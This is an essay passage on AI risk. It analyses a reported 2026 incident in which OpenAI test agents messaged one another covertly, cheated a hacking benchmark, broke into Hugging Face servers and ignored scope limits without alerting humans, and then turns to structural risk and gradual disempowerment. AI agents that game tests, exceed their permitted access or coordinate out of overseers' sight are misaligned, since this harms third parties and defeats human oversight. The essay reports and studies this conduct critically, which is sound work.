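Andler and Khamassi also suspect AI executives of using talk of existential threats to market their products and make themselves indispensable to governments. They end by asking whether the real threat might be a few enormously powerful individuals who rule over AI. Sadin would surely agree with the suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the machines pursue unwanted aims. There was some evidence about that nine months after the pair finished their draft.

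### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task step by step. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. They got into its servers and obtained some private data.

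Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's summary. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They were not paid, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

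The agents were trying to pass a test in which each task asked them to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a code as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task. But they had concluded from the published description of the test that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked.

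The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the code, so they could have handed it in days earlier and passed, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest time. Each agent could give more than one reason, and the investigators had little time to check the sorting.

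| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The reasons come from notes the models write while they work. Saying that an agent "wanted" or "believed" something summarises these notes and implies nothing about feelings.

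### What the agents' aims show

The incident is good evidence for the first part of the argument that Sadin rejected. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company, and nothing in the notes suggests jealousy or hatred. The agents broke in because it seemed useful for getting a pass mark. OpenAI says that some stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials because these might be "instrumentally useful" to the group, which is very close to Bostrom's own reasoning.

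The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible and that the others were doing it, and concluded, "We should continue." Some refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would be manipulation. But these concerns seldom changed what the agents did, and none of them tried to alert a human.

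Their attitude to their own survival is more surprising. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own run, so that others could learn something about the scorer. One with a large budget left reasoned that sacrifice was rational because its chance of passing was already near zero. A machine with an instinct for self-preservation would not do this. Russell's coffee robot, however, has a reason to stay switched on only because it needs to fetch the coffee, and by the same logic an agent that can no longer succeed has no reason to keep running. His argument doesn't explain why the agents tried to help others score well. OpenAI believes that the habit of communicating came from training that taught models to work in groups.

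The test itself is a reason for caution. The agents had orders to break into software, so it is less remarkable that they broke into more of it. Bostrom's claim covers almost any objective, but this one was unusually close to the misconduct. OpenAI's history of the affair partly reduces this doubt. The unauthorised messages began on 12 May, during training, when an agent left a note asking whether anyone had found a missing file. In another case, a model that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one training run because the training reinforced them.

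The incident shows very little about extinction. The agents pursued marks so narrowly that they wasted days on a scorer that wasn't there. The attack slowed on 12 July, when many of the runs stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face then locked out the rest. One agent that had lost its access assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The investigation did not cover whether the models would have done anything worse in other circumstances. Cotra, writing for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Redwood Research argued that agents could prepare a later takeover even if they remained "mostly myopic", for example by establishing a lasting foothold inside an AI company for later models to use. That worry is reasonable, but it is a forecast, and nothing of the kind had happened by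 July.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, models earn rewards for their results. On 26 August the largest planned run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models would pursue the aims it intended. The pause shows how seriously OpenAI took the incident, but it is not further evidence of what the models would do.

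The pause also fits poorly with Sadin's account, because he expects OpenAI to put profit above everything else, yet it accepted considerable expense and delays to its most advanced research. He could reply that OpenAI alone decided to pause and could reverse that decision at any time.

### Who was watching

Sadin's theory is better at explaining how the break-in could happen. In much of its other work, OpenAI used programs that read its models' working notes and raise an alarm, but it did not use them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company had also left out the instructions and controls that surround its public products. Later trials showed that these can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than a hundred.

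An OpenAI team had also seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown on 5 July didn't grasp what the messages meant. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to wipe the messages, and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) refers to this failure in its headline. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents.

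So delegation came first. OpenAI let tens of thousands of agents act for days without asking anyone's approval, which is the third of the faculties Sadin listed in 2016. Sadin worries most about people delegating the judgment of what is true, but nobody at OpenAI took an agent's word for the truth and acted on it. The company delegated the power to act and neglected to supervise it, so aletheic power doesn't explain what happened. Delegation also doesn't explain the agents' aim, since plenty of companies leave software running unattended over a weekend without it breaking into anything.

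Aletheic power does appear in two other places. One agent hesitated because the attack would do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent carried on, noting with relief that authorisation had arrived. This exchange closely fits Sadin's description of an order that leaves no time for examination, although no human gave or received the order.

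The other place is the investigation, where Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material for them. The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and many of the records of their work ran to millions of words or word fragments. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The researchers write that they had to defer to it substantially. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They disclose all this and add that they couldn't have done the work in the time available without the model. Even so, much of what the public knows about the agents' aims depends on the model's interpretation.

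### How the two dangers combine

Sadin presents the two dangers as alternatives, one imaginary and one real. Either can occur without the other. A driver can let her phone choose the route for years without the software ever pursuing an aim of its own, and a closely watched laboratory robot can throw an object it was supposed to carry. But when the two dangers occur together, each makes the other worse.

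Suppose a bank puts an AI agent in charge of its existing loans and tells it to keep recorded defaults below 5 per cent. Out of every hundred borrowers, eight stop paying. The agent is allowed to postpone payments, so it grants five of the eight a new postponement every month, and the recorded default rate is only 3 per cent. The manager takes this figure for the truth and lends more. An experienced clerk would have asked why the same five people kept getting more time, but the bank no longer employs one. The agent has no instinct and plans no rebellion. Its unwanted aim came from the bank's target, though the bank never intended this, and it did so much damage because nobody was left who would question the figure.

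The fear that AI will pursue its own goals, which Sadin called a fantasy, is also becoming a reason for more of the delegation he warned about. Since July, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of tests like this one, and it is working on systems that shut down the most serious cases without waiting for a person. This is a sensible response to agents that send thousands of messages in a night, but it means machines will increasingly decide whether other machines are misbehaving, and staff will find it ever harder to tell whether those decisions are right.

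Andler and Khamassi's remaining objection is that talk of distant catastrophe distracts people from harms that already exist. This can happen when a minister has only one afternoon for the whole subject. The objection applies much less to the people who run these systems, because some precautions help against both dangers. Under one of OpenAI's new rules, the staff who answer the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

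## Structural risk and gradual disempowerment, 2019–2026

In AI-risk research, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe described structural risk in 2019, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment in 2025. Both accounts start from competitive pressure, and neither depends on AI rebelling. For example, a company that pauses its AI agents after every unexplained alarm gets less done than a rival that lets them run, even if the people in charge of both are equally careful. Both accounts use competition to explain much of what Sadin attributes to ideology and comfort.

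### The brake at Uber

In early 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

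Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the crash to criticise the usual division of AI risks into misuse, when somebody uses a system for a bad purpose, and accidents, when a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both labels lead analysts to focus on the last step before the harm, and so on punishing a culprit or finding a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also ask whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person had acted differently. Often the answer is no, because somebody else under the same pressure would have done the same. After an avalanche, they write, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

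A technology can make disaster more likely even when it works as intended. Before the First World War, European armies planned to mobilise by rail, and their interlocking timetables forced a government to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about how much this contributed to the war. AI could have a similar effect if it helped states find one another's hidden missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting.

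The same reasoning applies to the bank that decides on a loan in forty seconds. Suppose the manager of another bank has read Sadin and has her clerks consider every application for a week. Applicants with good prospects get quick approval elsewhere and leave. The fast banks have already refused many of those who wait, so her losses rise unless her clerks are very good. Competition therefore keeps the banks fast even if nobody believes that a credit score is the truth about a person, and without any alliance of the kind Sadin described in 2018.

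A drawback of the word "structural" is that it suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this point in an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, noting that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Somebody at Uber still decided to turn off the brake. Sadin is too quick to find culprits, but he at least names companies and ministers who could have chosen otherwise.

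### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this way of thinking to whole societies. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they think economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned today. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a product. The other is that these institutions can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

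In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore compete mostly for money that people earned by working. States depend on people too. A government that wants skilled taxpayers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend the vote, and even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order. Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so doctrines that ruined their own communities tended to disappear with them.

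Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could replace people in nearly all mental work, which would leave them no other work to move to. Competition would push firms and countries to adopt it. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a country that insisted on human officers would worry about a neighbour that didn't. The change could begin before the machines were ready. A student who expects software to do the accounts in five years won't train as an accountant, firms won't pay to train one, and soon there are fewer accountants to fall back on.

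This could happen without any AI seeking power. Each system could do exactly what its user asked while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

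### A state that lives on machines

People who lose their wages will probably turn to the state, so much depends on the state. Suppose a country taxes wages at 40 per cent and profits at 20 per cent (all figures here are invented). Automation then moves most income from wages to profits, and the government raises the tax on profits to 30 per cent to make up the lost revenue.

| Out of every 100 of national income | Before automation | After automation | After the tax rise |
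|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Tax from wages | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Total tax | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 75% | 33% | 25% |

The budget is back where it started. If the economy has doubled in the meantime, the government has twice as much money as before and can pay everybody a decent income.

But the government's interests have changed. If worse schools lowered wages by a tenth, the treasury would once have lost 2.4 out of 32, and now it would lose 0.8. A government that cared only about revenue would have a third of its old reason to care about schools. A general strike could once have stopped the country, but now it would stop much less of it. And people whose taxes used to fund the state now wait for monthly payments from it.

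AI companies now provide most of the government's revenue and can threaten to move abroad, so ministers listen to them. The companies ask for looser rules on replacing staff, and wages fall further. They also run many of the services from which people get news and advice, and after some years this seems natural to most voters. Few object when the government lets AI draft its laws and run much of the police. By then the government can easily predict and break up protests without any officer having to decide whether to obey orders.

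In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains about how people respond to this argument. When they hear that workers may lose their economic power, they say the state will redistribute wealth. When they hear that the state may stop needing its citizens, they say democratic culture will restrain it, and if culture is in doubt, they go back to the economy or the government. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but each relies on an institution that also needs people less and less.

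The example assumes that a government serves whoever provides its revenue, which real governments don't always do. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and can't usefully strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. For the example to hold, elections would have to lose their influence over government. Kulveit and colleagues describe how that might happen, through complicated laws and dependence on AI advice, but not how quickly.

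Their main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes and can therefore be less responsive to them. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token (the fragment of text that a language model processes), makes the same comparison. It weakens the comparison by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia fits the theory better as a state that pays for a great deal and lets its citizens decide very little. Norway shows that oil needn't have this effect, although it was already a democracy when it found oil and never stopped taxing wages.

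### Models of the process

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the beginning of this process for the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and the economy grows by about 12 per cent. Tax receipts grow more slowly. The deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of national income if public services keep up with demand, but falls by 1.5 points if governments hold services at their present level.

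The tax base does erode, but at this scale a finance minister could cope. The outcome depends mostly on how much governments decide to spend on services, which Bastani and colleagues don't try to predict. In their model, everyone also stays employed and wages rise. The model doesn't cover whether a state that taxes wages less will listen to workers less, which is the step the disempowerment argument most depends on.

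A government could probably replace the lost revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tested a tax on AI income at rates from zero to 40 per cent. Companies responded by supplying less AI, and output fell to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level, but revenue kept rising with the rate. This result is ambiguous for Kulveit and colleagues. They recommend taxing AI income, partly to subsidise human work, but the more easily a state can fund itself from such a tax, the less it needs its citizens to earn anything.

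*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) simulates governments that attend to visible emergencies but miss slower losses. Its rates of decline come from other literature rather than measurement, so its estimates of when the losses become irreversible are little better than guesses.

The loss is hard to measure directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of company decisions that AI makes, how much popular content people still produce, and how complicated laws have become. These figures would indicate how far AI has spread, but any of them could change for other reasons. Many laws, for example, were already hard to understand before AI.

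*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a smaller case, one person who takes advice from an AI system, and compares ways of measuring her power. One established measure averages how well she could do across many possible goals. It gives a high score to someone who is "showered with reward" whatever she does, although she controls nothing. Another measures how much her actions affect what happens next but does not account for whether she could bring about anything she wants. The flaw in the first measure is relevant to Sadin's account because his contented users would score very well on that measure.

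### Who would lose power?

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the argument smart but unconvincing and asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Its main objection is that the AIs would have to collude against people, which American and Chinese systems are unlikely to do. This misses the argument, which is about rivalry. The banks, for example, made everyone expect an answer in forty seconds without having to conspire. The blog's better point is that if cheap copies of good models keep appearing, many people may own AI, and power may stay spread out.

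*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, argues that if human work becomes worthless, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. They would still decide what to buy, including which films and ideas, so they would keep influencing culture as well. The likely result is that a few people become extremely powerful. The post treats this as a serious danger, but a different one from everybody losing power. For even presidents and the heads of AI companies to lose power, something more has to go wrong, such as AI misleading its owners. Otherwise these few dozen people could ask a truthful system where things were heading and agree to stop. The author guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power to well-behaved AI are ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

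Kulveit answered in the comments that people can own something in name only. The British tax office still collects revenue for His Majesty, but the present king doesn't have the say that kings once had in what it took and how to spend it. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power without noticing. One was executed and another lost his throne, and their successors gave up the rest with those examples in mind.

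The critics seem right that the argument does not show that all of humanity would lose power. But for most people, who own little capital, the difference is small. The woman whom the bank refused is no better off if forty shareholders control the software and it has no aims of its own. Sadin never claimed that everybody would lose, and he could accept the critics' version without changing much of his account.

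As a remedy, the critical post also proposes that the state could give everyone capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that they wouldn't depend on the state's annual budget. This would help as long as the state kept protecting people's property. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but that wouldn't be possible in a fully automated economy.

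Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, because in their scenario every response makes the problem worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese state controls its companies more tightly. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

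Jedlička is right that the scenario has too little conflict. He is less fair in saying that it leaves out restraining forces, because Kulveit and colleagues spend a whole section on whether markets, states and cultures can keep one another in check. They conclude that such checks can backfire, so Jedlička would need to show where they hold. Of his examples, the Hollywood screenwriters of 2023 support his case better than the Luddites, who lost.

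### Comfort or competition

These researchers and Sadin seem to have worked independently of one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites no work by Sadin, Stiegler or Ellul, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention none of them.

The closest connection is with Ellul's question of whether technology has its own momentum. Kulveit and colleagues cite an article by Dafoe, who argued that people may be free to ignore economic and military competition for a while, but that it constrains what happens in the long run. They also quote political scientists who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Ellul would have agreed, but he treated this compulsion as a property of technique itself, whereas these writers trace it to firms and states that fear falling behind.

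Sadin's explanation is sometimes the better one. The French employment service automated its emails even though it has no competitors, and the coalition of interests that Sadin described in 2025 explains this well enough. Kulveit and colleagues do mention administrative savings and the appeal of patient AI companions, but competition between states has little to do with how an employment office answers its emails.

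Sadin has much less to offer in a real market. If a translation agency refuses AI and charges three times as much as its rivals, some customers will pay for the quality but most won't, and after a few years the agency may survive only as a luxury. Sadin can praise its owner, but he can't tell her how to stay in business. His charters for whole sectors would help if they also bound her competitors, as the screenwriters' contract did by covering all the big studios at once.

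Competition could also spread the harm that worries Sadin long before AI replaces anybody. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with other people who use AI. Suppose one magazine's advice columnist writes her own replies and another's pastes in a chatbot's advice. The second can answer fifty times as many readers, so she gets the work. She keeps her job, but the chatbot's advice on marriage reaches far more people than any human columnist's, perhaps without anyone intending it.

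### If the machines were right

Sadin objects to machine judgment even when it is exact. Kulveit and colleagues also think that accurate and well-meant systems could be harmful, but only if people lose the power to correct the system as a whole. The critical post challenges this view, describing humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent and arguing that not letting well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. This objection is hard to answer for anyone who judges institutions by whether they satisfy people.

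Two hypothetical countries show how Sadin's theory differs from the view of Kulveit and colleagues. In one, an AI system draws up a good budget every year. Voters could switch it off at the next election, but they are content, and hardly any of them could explain a single item in the budget. In the other, citizens distrust AI and argue brilliantly about public affairs, but their work has no economic value and a few foreign companies own the economy. Sadin's theory is a criticism of the first country and barely applies to the second. Kulveit and colleagues would see danger in both, but in the first mainly because voters might lose the power to switch off the system.

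They think even a comfortable future would be an enormous loss if humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it had chosen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset goals. It describes the loss of control as an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational, which is close to Sadin's description of the driver and the clerk. But neither work explains what a person gains by judging for herself when she could have an equally good judgment without effort.

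This gap causes a problem inside the theory. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want. If AI produced most of the culture, people might come to want whatever they were getting, and a measure of how well institutions satisfy them would then improve. Calling this change a loss requires a reason to value judgment apart from its results. Sadin has one, although he ties it to a doubtful picture of human nature.

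*Memetic Capture* (2026) comes closer to Sadin by treating culture as the starting point of disempowerment, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. That claim is too confident, since researchers still dispute how large those effects were. Even so, disempowerment could plausibly begin in culture, because voters who no longer practise weighing difficult questions are unlikely to notice when elections stop giving them any to decide.

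### How far the loss could go

Sadin expects politics to end but humanity to survive. Kulveit and colleagues think that absolute disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need land and energy and other users might outbid them. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance of extinction through gradual disempowerment at about 50 per cent. That is a personal belief, and it is hard to take as a forecast because so many steps separate job losses from extinction.

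The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would take away people's means of recovering what they lose, whereas Sadin worries that people won't want to use those means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The loss Sadin describes, of abilities that people give up and seldom recover, doesn't meet that definition. A country whose citizens can no longer write a decent letter could teach its children to write again, provided that it still had schools, money and a government that responded to parents. Hebrew speakers made a larger recovery when they revived the language for everyday speech.

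Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI income that pay for human participation, and AI delegates that argue on each person's behalf, which Sadin would almost certainly oppose. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, since the more a rule costs, the more a company or country gains by evading it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are somewhat more hopeful, citing the Montreal Protocol, in which competing countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But manufacturers could develop other chemicals that did the same job, whereas a bank that gives up instant decisions has no equally fast substitute.

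Any such agreement also needs public support, which Sadin can help build. Voters will accept slower loans and more expensive translations only if they think human judgment is worth it, and a model of tax revenue won't convince them. Their support would in turn make refusal practical. If every bank had to have a clerk weigh each application before rejecting it, the manager who takes a week would lose far fewer of her good customers to faster rivals, at least until a foreign lender's app offered them an answer in forty seconds.
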